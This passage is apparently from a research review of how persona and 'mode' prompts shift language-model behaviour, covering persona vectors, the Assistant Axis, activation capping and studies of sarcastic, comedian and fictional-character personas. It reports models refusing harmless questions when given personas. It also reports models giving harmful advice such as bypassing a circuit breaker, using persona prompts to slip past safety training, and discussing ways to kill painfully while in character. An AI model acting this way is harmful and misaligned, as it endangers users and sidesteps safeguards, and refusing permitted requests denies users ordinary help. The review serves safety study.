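A further test varied how closely the system prompt resembled the rival character. This time the rival was helpful but had three distinctive features: sarcasm, numbered lists and a closing sentence in French. The team added these features to the prompt one at a time, and each prompt explicitly ruled out the features it didn't include. As the prompt included more features, the model used the rival's animal more and the ordinary helper's animal less. The rival's animal was already more common with two features,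 and the helper's had almost disappeared with all three.

The order made little difference to this pattern. One version began with the French sentence and then added lists, with instructions to stay polite and avoid sarcasm. Those two formatting rules were enough to make the rival's animal dominant. In this model, numbered lists were evidence about who was speaking, though a designer might regard them as layout.

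These results closely match the problem with modes. The model was prompted to be sarcastic, and it also talked about crows because it had learned that sarcastic people do. The talk of crows fits the definition of an off-target effect, without the usual argument over what the word "sarcastic" might cover. The source of the habit is also clear, because the team invented it.

The main difference from a mode in a real product is that the team trained the habit into the model by fine-tuning it on 2,000 stories for each pairing of character and animal. A real product's mode depends on associations the model learned from far more varied text. The habits transferred much more weakly when the team mixed the stories into text resembling ordinary pre-training data, in tests on a model without post-training. The experiment therefore shows that a persona prompt can bring out habits it never mentions,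 but it doesn't measure how often "Unhinged" does this in Grok.

### Other explanations

Persona selection is one possible explanation for a mode's side effects. The table compares its predictions with those of three rival explanations for a case where a designer puts the word "unhinged" in a system prompt without explaining it.

| Explanation | Expected effect of the bare word | Result that would count against it |
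|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Many traits shift together, towards those of people whom writers call unhinged | The talk becomes wild but opinions and judgement stay the same |
| Literal instruction-following | The talk becomes wild and erratic, and nothing else changes | Unrelated choices change as well |
| Word association | Words that often appear near "unhinged" become more likely | The effect vanishes when the prompt applies the word to something else, such as a film |
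| Learned self-model | The Assistant plays a part but keeps most of its own preferences | The word changes those preferences as easily as it changes the tone |

Literal instruction-following can't explain the crows, since no instruction mentioned them, but it might still be a good description of how unmodified models handle most labels. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) sets out a way to test this. The researchers describe a person with a high or low appetite for risk and ask the model to choose as that person, first between sales regions with the same expected volume and then between two phone cases that differ only in colour. The person's attitude to risk should affect only the choice of region.

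Both questions are necessary, because a model that ignored the persona would pass the phone case test. A test of "unhinged" also needs two measures, one of whether the talk became wilder and one of something the word doesn't cover. Studies of sarcastic prompts in models without planted habits come closer to such a test than *Story Imprinting* does.

Longer persona prompts can change what a model prefers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, the same 500 tasks under fifteen personas and with no persona, to find personas that measurably shifted its preferences away from the Assistant's. But each persona prompt was a paragraph long, so a shift could come from the details rather than the type of character.

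Word association is a more serious alternative explanation. The fine-tuned model may have learned only that crows tend to appear in sarcastic text, without learning anything that deserves to be called a character. The test with French and lists is especially open to this explanation because both features are visible in the text. The stories with the rival's animal were full of French sentences and numbered lists, so the model could have treated these as cues in their own right.

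Two other experiments in *Story Imprinting* are harder to explain this way. In the first, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice, and the wording of both the insult and the advice varied between stories. Afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The test conversations used scenarios that weren't in the stories, including one in which the Assistant recommended bypassing a circuit breaker.

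In the second, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets and never mentioned disliking them. Only the narration hinted at the dislike, for instance by having a character's fingers pause over the keyboard. The team used two other AI models to find and remove stories that stated the preference outright. Before training, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 36% of the time. This fell to 16% after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike spreadsheets and rose to 66% after stories about helpers who seemed to like them. The stories also affected choices they didn't cover, such as whether to help with a logic puzzle or recommend a comforting novel. The model had apparently inferred an attitude from body language and then expressed it as a choice, which is hard to explain if it had only learned which words appear together.

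The team warns, however, that its results may conflict with persona selection. Marks and colleagues treat training examples as evidence about what the Assistant is like, but these stories are about other people and contain no direct evidence about the Assistant. Pre-training is also unlikely to have included a helpful character who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't", so there was probably no such persona to select.

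They suggest instead that the model matches patterns in its internal state. Just after the trigger, a chat with a polite Assistant puts the model in a state similar to the one produced by a story about a polite helper, and the model tends to repeat whatever followed that state in training. The effect is stronger when the two states are more similar. This explains how the model can link an arbitrary habit to a whole class of people, which persona selection could cover only with a broader definition of a character.

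The two accounts disagree mainly about how training shapes the Assistant. Both predict that a mode name will bring in unrequested habits, but they differ on how often those habits should appear together. If the prompt makes the model choose among whole characters, then insults, odd beliefs and reckless advice should cluster in the same conversations, as in the example where one insult raised the chance of another to 75%. If the prompt activates separate patterns that each resemble it a little, the traits could appear more independently. The average rates the team reports for its gradual test can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require counting how often the traits occur together.

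The remaining rival explanation treats the Assistant as more than one character among many. The LessWrong essay *role playing vs self modelling* compares a model that takes itself to be the Assistant with one that takes itself to be John F. Kennedy. The second model keeps encountering evidence that it is wrong, while the first finds the users, memory files and tools for running code that it would expect. The Assistant is therefore a far more workable self-model, meaning a system's account of what it is. The essay still gives persona selection some credit, because developers partly decide what the character is by specifying it in training.

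On this view, the Assistant has a fairly stable idea of itself. A model told to be "unhinged" might shout and swear but would still treat itself as an AI system talking to a user, and a human biography in the prompt would be harder to sustain as the conversation went on. Some findings in *Story Imprinting* fit this view. The fine-tuned models usually still identified as an AI even while they copied human characters' habits.

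The Assistant also seems to have features that nobody specified. In another of the team's experiments, the helpers differed only in the university on their mugs and sweatshirts. The Assistant adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities such as Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, and that of helpers from less prestigious ones in 21.7%. It also picked up the elite characters' moral views. When they argued for putting future generations first, the model took that side in 54.8% of its open-ended answers, compared with 27.5% when the two views were spread evenly across universities. The Assistant may resemble elite graduates because of a self-model formed in training, or for the simpler reason, which the team mentions, that it is a technical expert on many subjects.

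A model doesn't need a well-established self to acquire unrequested habits from a description of who is speaking. The team repeated the animal experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has had no post-training and therefore has no built-in Assistant. They used sample dialogues to set up either a helpful assistant or Fred, a sarcastic friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant took up the habits of helpful characters, and Fred took more from sarcastic and dismissive ones. A self-model might still make a deployed chatbot more resistant to a mode's name.

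## What a persona prompt changes inside the model

The explanations above disagree partly about a model's internal state, which researchers can examine in models whose parameters are public. A model runs its calculation in successive stages called layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of several thousand activations is a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which some activations rise together while others fall. A direction tracks sarcasm if the activations shift along it whenever the model writes sarcastically.

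A mode prompt changes the activations, because the model computes them from all the text so far.

### Building a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding the direction that goes with a trait. An AI model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other discouraging it, and 40 questions that give the trait a chance to show. Half the questions are for finding the direction and the rest are for testing it, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt, and a judge model discards replies that don't match their prompt.

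The researchers then average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies and subtract one average from the other:

**v** = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The result, **v**, is the persona vector. To measure how far a new activation **a** lies in that direction, they project it onto **v**:

score = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖

Here **a** · **v** means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products, and ‖**v**‖ is the length of **v**.

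Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. Two sarcastic replies have average activations of (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two plain replies have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference **v** is (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. A new activation of (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. The plain mean scores 2.8 and the sarcastic mean scores 7.8, so the new activation is 40% of the way from plain to sarcastic.

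An activation of (0, 6) also scores 4.8, although it is far from (4, 3). Two modes could likewise have the same sarcasm score and differ in almost everything else.

Researchers can also add a multiple of **v** to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. In the example, adding **v** to the plain mean gives the sarcastic mean. If steering makes real replies more sarcastic, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour.

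### Reading the prompt before the reply begins

A model processes the system prompt before it writes anything, so a researcher can compute the score at the prompt's last token. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They had another AI model write five system prompts for each level of a trait, from 1 to 5, and compared the requested level with the score.

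Karny and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the scores that the requested level accounts for. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for flattery and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination (making things up). They suspect that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that refusals left them with fewer good examples of the traits that safety training discourages.

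These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team used the same comparison to pick the layer with the best average fit. They also relate the score to the prompt, not the reply. The model's activations reflect how much formality a prompt asks for, but the reply might still be more or less formal.

The team found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A bare label such as "Mode: Unhinged" could therefore get a misleading score, even though designers most need to know what a word does when it appears in a label like this.

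Karny and colleagues also asked 80 people to write a prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict its traits. On 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse, the predictions differed significantly from the scores. Some mismatches may come from errors in the scores, which nobody had checked against the chatbots' replies. Still, people who write a persona prompt may have only a rough idea of what it will do.

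### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters. They tested 275 roles, including editors, gamers, ghosts and oracles, on three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 replies per role. A judge model then separated the replies that fully played the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and collected another 1,200 replies from the default Assistant.

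The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the roles differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the next most spread-out direction, and so on. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The roles' positions along this direction also matched closely across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

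On a scale where the roles span 0 to 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end. It was at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine directions, so it was extreme only on the first. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, by subtracting the average for the fully played roles from the average for the default Assistant.

The table gives some of the roles and traits whose vectors were most and least like the default Assistant's activations.

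| Model | Most like the Assistant | Least like the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, specialist; calm, methodical | Fool, zealot; petty, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | Facilitator, collaborator; earnest, meticulous | Pirate, comedian; flippant, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher, reviewer; patient, diplomatic | Narcissist, procrastinator; edgy, sarcastic |

Several words in the right-hand column could be mode names. Judging by this list, xAI's unhinged comedian would probably move one of these models much further from its Assistant persona than OpenAI's "Professional" would. Lu and colleagues tested neither prompt, and their three models are smaller and older than the ones behind Grok and ChatGPT.

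The axis seems to originate in pre-training, as the persona selection model would predict. The researchers took two models that had no post-training, steered them towards the Assistant end of the axis, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious roles less often.

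Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on a character's identity. The researchers tested this with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which a chat model normally plays while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist, it ordinarily answered a question about its origins by naming Alibaba. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, a detail it made up. Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose.

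### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model that has moved away from the Assistant behaves worse later. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each one with 440 different harmful requests. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second reply at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

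"Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Moving away from the Assistant thus seems to make harm possible, while the character that replaces it affects how much harm follows. A mode's distance from the default would help warn a designer of possible harm, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the mode is actually harmful.

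The user's messages also affect the model's persona. In simulated conversations without a system prompt, the models stayed near the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message alone predicted the position of the next reply fairly well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77.

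In another conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Qwen's activations started far from the Assistant persona but returned to it after several ordinary requests for explanations, and Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. A mode's effect could be just as uneven. A tester who tried "Unhinged" only on programming questions might see the model return to the Assistant persona and miss how the mode changes its replies to a distressed user.

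### Limiting the movement

The researchers then tried to stop models from moving too far, with a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation **h** as follows:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **v** is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If the activation's position along **v** is below τ, the formula adds just enough of **v** to bring it up to τ. Otherwise, the second term is zero and the activation doesn't change.

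The two-number example shows this if the direction (3, 4) now stands for the Assistant Axis. Scaled to a length of 1, it is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 2) has a position of 2.8, which is 2 below a τ of 4.8. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.2, 3.6), whose position is 4.8.

Lu and colleagues set τ at about the Assistant's typical position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get past safety training. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so new tests might give less favourable results.

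Capping would be an awkward remedy for a mode's side effects, because someone who selects "Unhinged" wants the model to stop behaving like the Assistant. One result hints that capping could reduce the side effects while preserving the persona. When the researchers replayed the conversation about inside information with capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested lawful alternatives. That is only one conversation, and nobody has shown that a model playing a comedian would still be funny with capping.

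### Where the network controls style

Researchers usually steer a model by changing its residual stream, a running total to which every part of the network adds its output. The stream carries facts and grammar along with style, so a large change can damage the text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific part of the model to change.

Researchers studied persona vectors for six traits, including humour, passion and malice, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each vector's direction changed sharply after one particular attention layer, then stayed stable through later layers. An attention layer contains many heads, which bring information from earlier tokens, such as those in the system prompt, to the current one. In each model, the same three heads in that layer contributed most to the vectors for all six traits. The researchers named them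 style modulation heads.

They then used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each does. With a system prompt asking for a trait, they set the outputs of the most important heads to zero, first in that layer and then in two others. The trait largely disappeared from the replies, while removing random heads had no such effect. The model's general knowledge and the coherence of its text held up. This is the most direct evidence here of how a persona prompt works. Much of the prompt's effect on these traits seems to pass through a small number of heads, though the wider ablation suggests that it doesn't come from three heads alone.

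Steering only these heads did less damage than steering the residual stream. In Qwen, the researchers measured how much humour they could add while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. The average humour score was 60.7 when they steered the heads and 17.8 when they steered the usual point in the residual stream. Across both models, steering the heads gave the best trade-off in 20 of 24 comparisons.

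The results were more mixed for harmful traits. In Llama, another method was better at increasing malice, flattery and hallucination. Steering the heads towards harmful behaviour also sometimes reduced knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful replies depend on more than style. If the same is true of the models behind commercial assistants, a designer could probably isolate the shouting and jokes of an "unhinged" mode more easily than any contempt or reckless advice that came with them. The two larger models they examined had style modulation heads in several layers, so separating style from content may be harder in those models.

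Their work also gives a reason for caution about capping. As they increased the steering, scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed, even after the text became incoherent. An instruction-following test also failed to detect the early damage. Lu and colleagues relied partly on similar tests, so their stable scores don't guarantee that capping preserved the quality of the writing.

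### The word and the text around it

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a name. One sample prompt from Lu and colleagues, "You are a programmer with encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages and technologies," both names a role and describes it. The vector for "programmer" is an average over replies to five such prompts, so it mixes any effect of the word with the effects of the descriptions. The empathy prompt that Karny and colleagues print describes compassion and careful listening without using the word "empathy." Measuring a name's effect would require testing the same prompt with and without the name.

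In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models. One of them, OpenAI's safety-trained gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples when "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there were none to average into a vector. This comes closer to showing the effect of a single word, but the prompts also told the model to show the trait, and it may have been refusing that instruction as much as the word.

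Despite the refusal, the model was capable of the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues built the vector from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original. With a neutral system prompt, the original's average score for evil rose as high as 62 out of 100, though individual replies varied enormously. In some replies, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then changed course. A developer therefore can't conclude from a model's rejection of a mode's name that the model can't adopt the character behind it. However, the researchers didn't test random vectors of the same size, so part of the effect could come simply from disturbing the model.

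They also found that combining two traits doesn't always produce both. They steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened markedly in 40. All 40 of those pairs combined traits that the model doesn't normally show. Steering at full strength is cruder than a prompt, but a mode that combines several unusual traits, as ChatGPT's "Cynical" does, may not show each one as strongly as its designer intended.

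A persona vector also shouldn't be treated as a character stored inside the model, because a direction can predict a behaviour, and even cause it, without being the only direction that does. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, argue that a persona occupies several directions at once. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish activations for prompts with and without a persona instruction, then removed the direction it had used. They repeated this until a new classifier could do no better than guessing.

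Using all the directions gave more control in many cases than using a single averaged direction. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, using all of them could raise emoji use by 71% or cut it by 54%, compared with 30% and 17% for the single direction. But the single direction was better at reducing refusals. Some of the extra directions may reflect the wording of the instruction rather than the persona, because the classifier worked on activations from the prompt, including the instruction.

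A sarcasm vector is an average over hundreds of replies, so it can't be used to tell whether individual traits occur together. A high score is therefore not enough to determine whether a mode has produced a whole sarcastic character or only strengthened separate habits.

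## Measured effects that go beyond what the prompt asked for

A persona prompt can shift a model's activations without changing much that a user would notice. In 2025 and 2026, four research teams measured models' replies, using prompts for sarcasm, comedy, fictional characters and personality traits. None set out to separate the changes a prompt requested from those it didn't, so their results should be read alongside the wording of their prompts.

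Some effects fall between requested and off-target. For example, a prompt that asks the model to play a pirate doesn't request swearing, but anyone who has read a pirate story would expect it. If the model also got worse at arithmetic, that effect would be off-target because the role doesn't imply it.

### Sarcasm and scores for harm

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, gave three models a sarcastic persona and tracked it over 100 turns. Their prompt describes a consultant, expert or coach "intentionally designed to be cynical and sarcastic". It tells the model to mock the user mildly, imply that their questions are naive, joke about serious matters and "Try to piss the user off". It also requires sound, helpful advice and includes three sample dialogues.

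The models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote 100 scripts containing only the user's side of a conversation, with 25 each on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Each model answered every script once with no persona, once with the sarcastic one and once with a cold, machine-like one, for a total of 90,000 replies. Fixed scripts make the conditions easy to compare, but the scripted user never reacts to an insult, while a real person might get angry or leave.

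DeepSeek-V3 then scored every reply from 1 to 7 on five measures, including how harmful it seemed, how much negative emotion it would cause and how inappropriate it was. The table gives the average rise in these scores over the first 33 turns, compared with the same model without a persona.

| Model | Harm | Negative emotion | Inappropriate communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.92 | +2.99 | +3.37 |
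| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +2.79 | +4.05 | +4.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.90 | +3.10 | +3.50 |

A score can rise by at most 6 points on this scale, so these changes are large. The last two columns show effects the prompt requested, since a model that tries to annoy people should cause negative emotion.

The rise in the harm scores is harder to classify because they measure perceived harm. A joke at the expense of someone with depression can seem harmful even if the advice that follows is good. Much of the rise is therefore expected, given the instruction to joke about serious matters. Dangerous advice would be off-target, because the prompt rules it out, but none of the five measures isolates the quality of the advice, so the scores are not evidence that sarcasm made the models' advice worse.

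Reani and colleagues also tested an openly unethical persona, whose prompt they withheld. They sent each model the same message about mental health 100 times. In all 100 trials, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona, DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error, and Gemini complied. The persona prompt did request the harm, and results from a single message can't establish a general rate of compliance. Still, a mode prompt tested on one company's model may not be equally safe on another's.

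### Comedians, stereotypes and toxicity

Comedy is a better place to look for off-target effects, because someone who asks for jokes usually hasn't asked for ethnic stereotypes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the openings of 10,000 Reddit jokes and had them write the punchlines. The basic prompt asked the model to complete the joke in under 50 words, "making the whole thing funny".

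In a second condition, the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to "Speak exactly like" one of 50 comedians, from Bob Hope to Sarah Silverman, and copy that person's style and words. The template comes from *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, the 2023 paper by Ameet Deshpande and colleagues that this line of research grew from. The experiment produced five punchlines for each opening, or about 15 million jokes in total.

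The researchers rated the jokes in two ways. They used classifiers, small models trained only to detect stereotypes or toxic language, and they asked a general-purpose language model to put each joke into one of three categories. These are the averages across the six models:

| Measure | Basic prompt | Comedian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, by classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical, by language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
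| Toxic, by classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, by language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

The comedian prompt added 1 to 5 percentage points to rates that were already very high. Ordinary requests for jokes would probably give lower rates, because the researchers deliberately chose neutral openings from jokes with stereotypical punchlines.

The results also varied widely between models. The share of jokes that the language model rated toxic rose from 28.5% to 41.0% for Mistral Small 24B but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.3% to 33.9%. OLMo-2 13B produced fewer stereotypes as a comedian than with the basic prompt.

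Whether the extra toxicity is off-target depends on the comedian. Don Rickles was famous for insulting his audience, so his name implies insults. But the list also includes Mary Tyler Moore, who was best known for gentle sitcoms, so a rise in toxic jokes under her name would be off-target. Dogra and colleagues pooled the results for all 50 comedians, so their averages can't separate the two cases.

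Jokes with stereotypes or toxicity also tended to be rated funnier. The language model rated 80.9% of strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", compared with 68.7% of jokes without stereotypes. It gave the same rating to 90.5% of mildly toxic jokes and 61% to 64% of non-toxic ones, depending on which model wrote them. Over all the jokes, the correlations with humour were weak, at about 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity.

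There is less evidence that people share this preference. The satirical headlines tested came from an earlier study in which people had judged how funny they were. Among GPT-4's headlines, 8 of the 39 funny ones (20.5%) contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the 55 unfunny ones (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT-3.5's funny headlines were toxic slightly less often than its unfunny ones.

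Because of the automatic raters' preference, a developer who uses such a rater to pick the funniest of several replies, or to train a comedy mode, could still get more stereotypes without asking for them.

The researchers added a request to avoid being offensive, which helped only partly. The share of stereotypical jokes from Mistral's 8B model fell from 60.9% to 43.9%, but its share of toxic jokes barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.1%. OLMo-2 13B showed the same pattern, with smaller reductions in stereotypes. A line such as "be funny but not offensive" may therefore achieve much less than a designer expects, at least in models of this size.

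One reason may be that the model assigns a high probability to some of these punchlines. For the OLMo models, strongly stereotypical punchlines were slightly more predictable than those without stereotypes. For the other three models they were less predictable, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Fictional characters and unrelated requests

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested whether a persona affects requests unrelated to it. Their system prompt begins "You are embodying the role of", followed by a character's name and a description about a paragraph long. It then instructs the model to stay in character, engage with the user's questions and never reveal that it is an AI.

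The eight characters include Michael Scott (the clueless manager from *The Office*), the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and HAL 9000 (the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*). The researchers tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini-2.5-flash.

The safety test was XSTest, a set of 450 questions. Some are harmful, while others only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the same models without a persona. A tester who measured only one kind of question would have missed one of these effects.

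The answers to harmful questions range from alarming to harmless. When a user asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, discussed pressure points. When asked about sniping at a local politician, the smaller Gemma model, playing Michael Scott, talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the public. The scoring rules count any attempt to answer as a non-refusal, even a joke or a digression, so the increase in compliance includes replies that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

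The instruction to stay in character arguably implies Lestat's answer, since the character is a killer. But the prompt doesn't tell the model to drop its safety rules, and a designer offering a vampire for entertainment would not have wanted that answer. Most refusals of harmless questions more clearly go beyond what the prompt asked for, but some fit the character. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address on the grounds that Juno wasn't a Disney character's personal assistant.

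The clearest off-target effect was on ordinary instructions. Models with personas generally satisfied fewer of the constraints in IFBench, a set of 294 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Playing a vampire doesn't prevent a model from using conjunctions, and the prompt had asked the model to engage with the user's questions.

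The gap between persona and baseline was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. A playful mode could therefore make an assistant slightly worse at following formatting requests, and a designer who checked only for offensive language would miss this.

### Traits that sound harmless

A designer may expect trouble from a word like "unhinged", but not from "outgoing" or "balanced". The best evidence on favourable and neutral descriptions comes from *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025). The study used the Big Five, psychologists' standard list of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

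Each system prompt tells the model to respond "in a way that matches this description", then lists adjectives for a high, medium or low level of one trait. The description for low conscientiousness includes "extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". The models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Llama. The researchers used standard tests with fixed answers, so most of the results don't depend on grading by another model.

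The table shows some of the changes, in percentage points, compared with a neutral system prompt. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the ethics tests require it to make moral judgements.

| Description in the prompt | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | Ethics of duty | GPT-4.1 +3.5; Llama 3 70B +6.9 |
| High extraversion | TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 −4.6; Llama 4 −6.8; Llama 3 −9.4 |
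| Medium agreeableness | TruthfulQA | Llama 4 +9.2 |
| Medium on all five traits | TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 +3.9 |
| High neuroticism | Everyday morality | Llama 3 70B −10.5 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism | Everyday morality | GPT-4.1 −26.4; Llama 3 70B −22.0 |

The extraversion result matters most for mode names, because most people regard being outgoing as a good quality. Being outgoing doesn't require repeating misconceptions, so the fall in truthfulness is off-target. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that exam would have concluded that the persona was harmless.

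However, each adjective came with "extremely", so the prompt describes a caricature. Calling an assistant "friendly" once might have a much smaller effect, or none.

The extraversion prompt also changed how GPT-4.1 described itself. On a questionnaire about antisocial traits, its narcissism score rose from 3.1 to the maximum of 5, and its psychopathy score rose from 1.3 to 2.9. The prompt partly implies the rise in narcissism, which overlaps with enjoying attention, but it is much harder to see how it implies the rise in psychopathy.

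A neutral personality description also changes a model's behavior. By default, GPT-4.1 rated itself as highly agreeable, at 4.1 out of 5. Asking for a medium level of every trait lowered this to 3.1, because the model's default was well above the middle of the scale. The same prompt raised its self-rated psychopathy to 2.8, but also made it more truthful. A designer who wrote "balanced" into a mode prompt might make the assistant less pleasant and more accurate, and a personality questionnaire would show only the first change.

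Prompting Llama 4 for medium agreeableness lowered its self-rated agreeableness by about a point. Its truthfulness also rose by 9.2 percentage points, while its general knowledge fell by only 0.9. Some of the model's default pleasantness may reduce its accuracy. But this is one model on one test, and it doesn't show that asking for extra warmth would make a model less truthful.

The largest reported effects come from low conscientiousness, which Fitz and colleagues found lowered safety test scores by 20 to 40 points from the default in three models. When they compared high and low conscientiousness across reworded prompts, the average gaps were mostly between 3 and 14 points, with a gap of 4 for general knowledge. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, since moving from high to low should normally have a larger effect than moving from the default to low. The smaller figures are probably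 more reliable, because they come from many wordings.

Much of that decline was close to what the prompt requested, since a model told to match the description "extremely careless" can be expected to get questions wrong. The biggest change in the comparison was in how often models admitted a mistake after the researchers challenged their answers. That rate rose from 29% to 76%, which also fits a description that begins with "extremely unsure".

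WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The researchers also count lower scores on it as a loss in safety, although a model with a lower score would usually seem less dangerous.

None of the four teams tested the bare words "warm", "honest" or "balanced". The cold persona in Reani and colleagues' experiment, which is close to the opposite of "warm", lowered scores for empathetic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points, but its prompt explicitly ruled out empathy. So the evidence that an approving word can have side effects comes mainly from prompts that list exaggerated adjectives.

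### How long the effects last

Persona effects often weaken during a conversation, but the rate depends on the model. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, the sarcastic persona's harm scores fell by about 1.9 points over 100 turns in both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's fell by only 0.2, and its decline in negative emotion wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also averaged the distance between each sarcastic reply and the default reply to the same message, using all three measures of unpleasantness. From the early to the late parts of the conversations, this distance fell from 2.78 to 1.16 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 2.84 to 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini. For Gemini, it fell only from 3.80 to 3.65, so a user of its sarcastic mode would still be getting insults after 100 messages.

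The cold persona faded in all three models, though less steeply than sarcasm did in the two models where sarcasm faded. Replies gradually became warmer and more humanlike, despite instructions to sound like a machine. Sarcasm faded most in conversations about finance and least in those about entertainment, while coldness faded most in conversations about mental health.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues examined fading in more detail, using two kinds of conversation, each over 100 rounds long. One was an interview, with questions about the character's childhood or favourite book. The other consisted of ordinary requests that people had made to chatbots, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the test questions at each point. This let them measure the effect of length without generating a new long conversation for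 every question.

The models lost their characters in both settings, but more quickly when handling ordinary requests. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that requests for help with code or writing keep a model near its Assistant persona. The conversations were well within each model's limit on input length, so the models could still read the system prompt.

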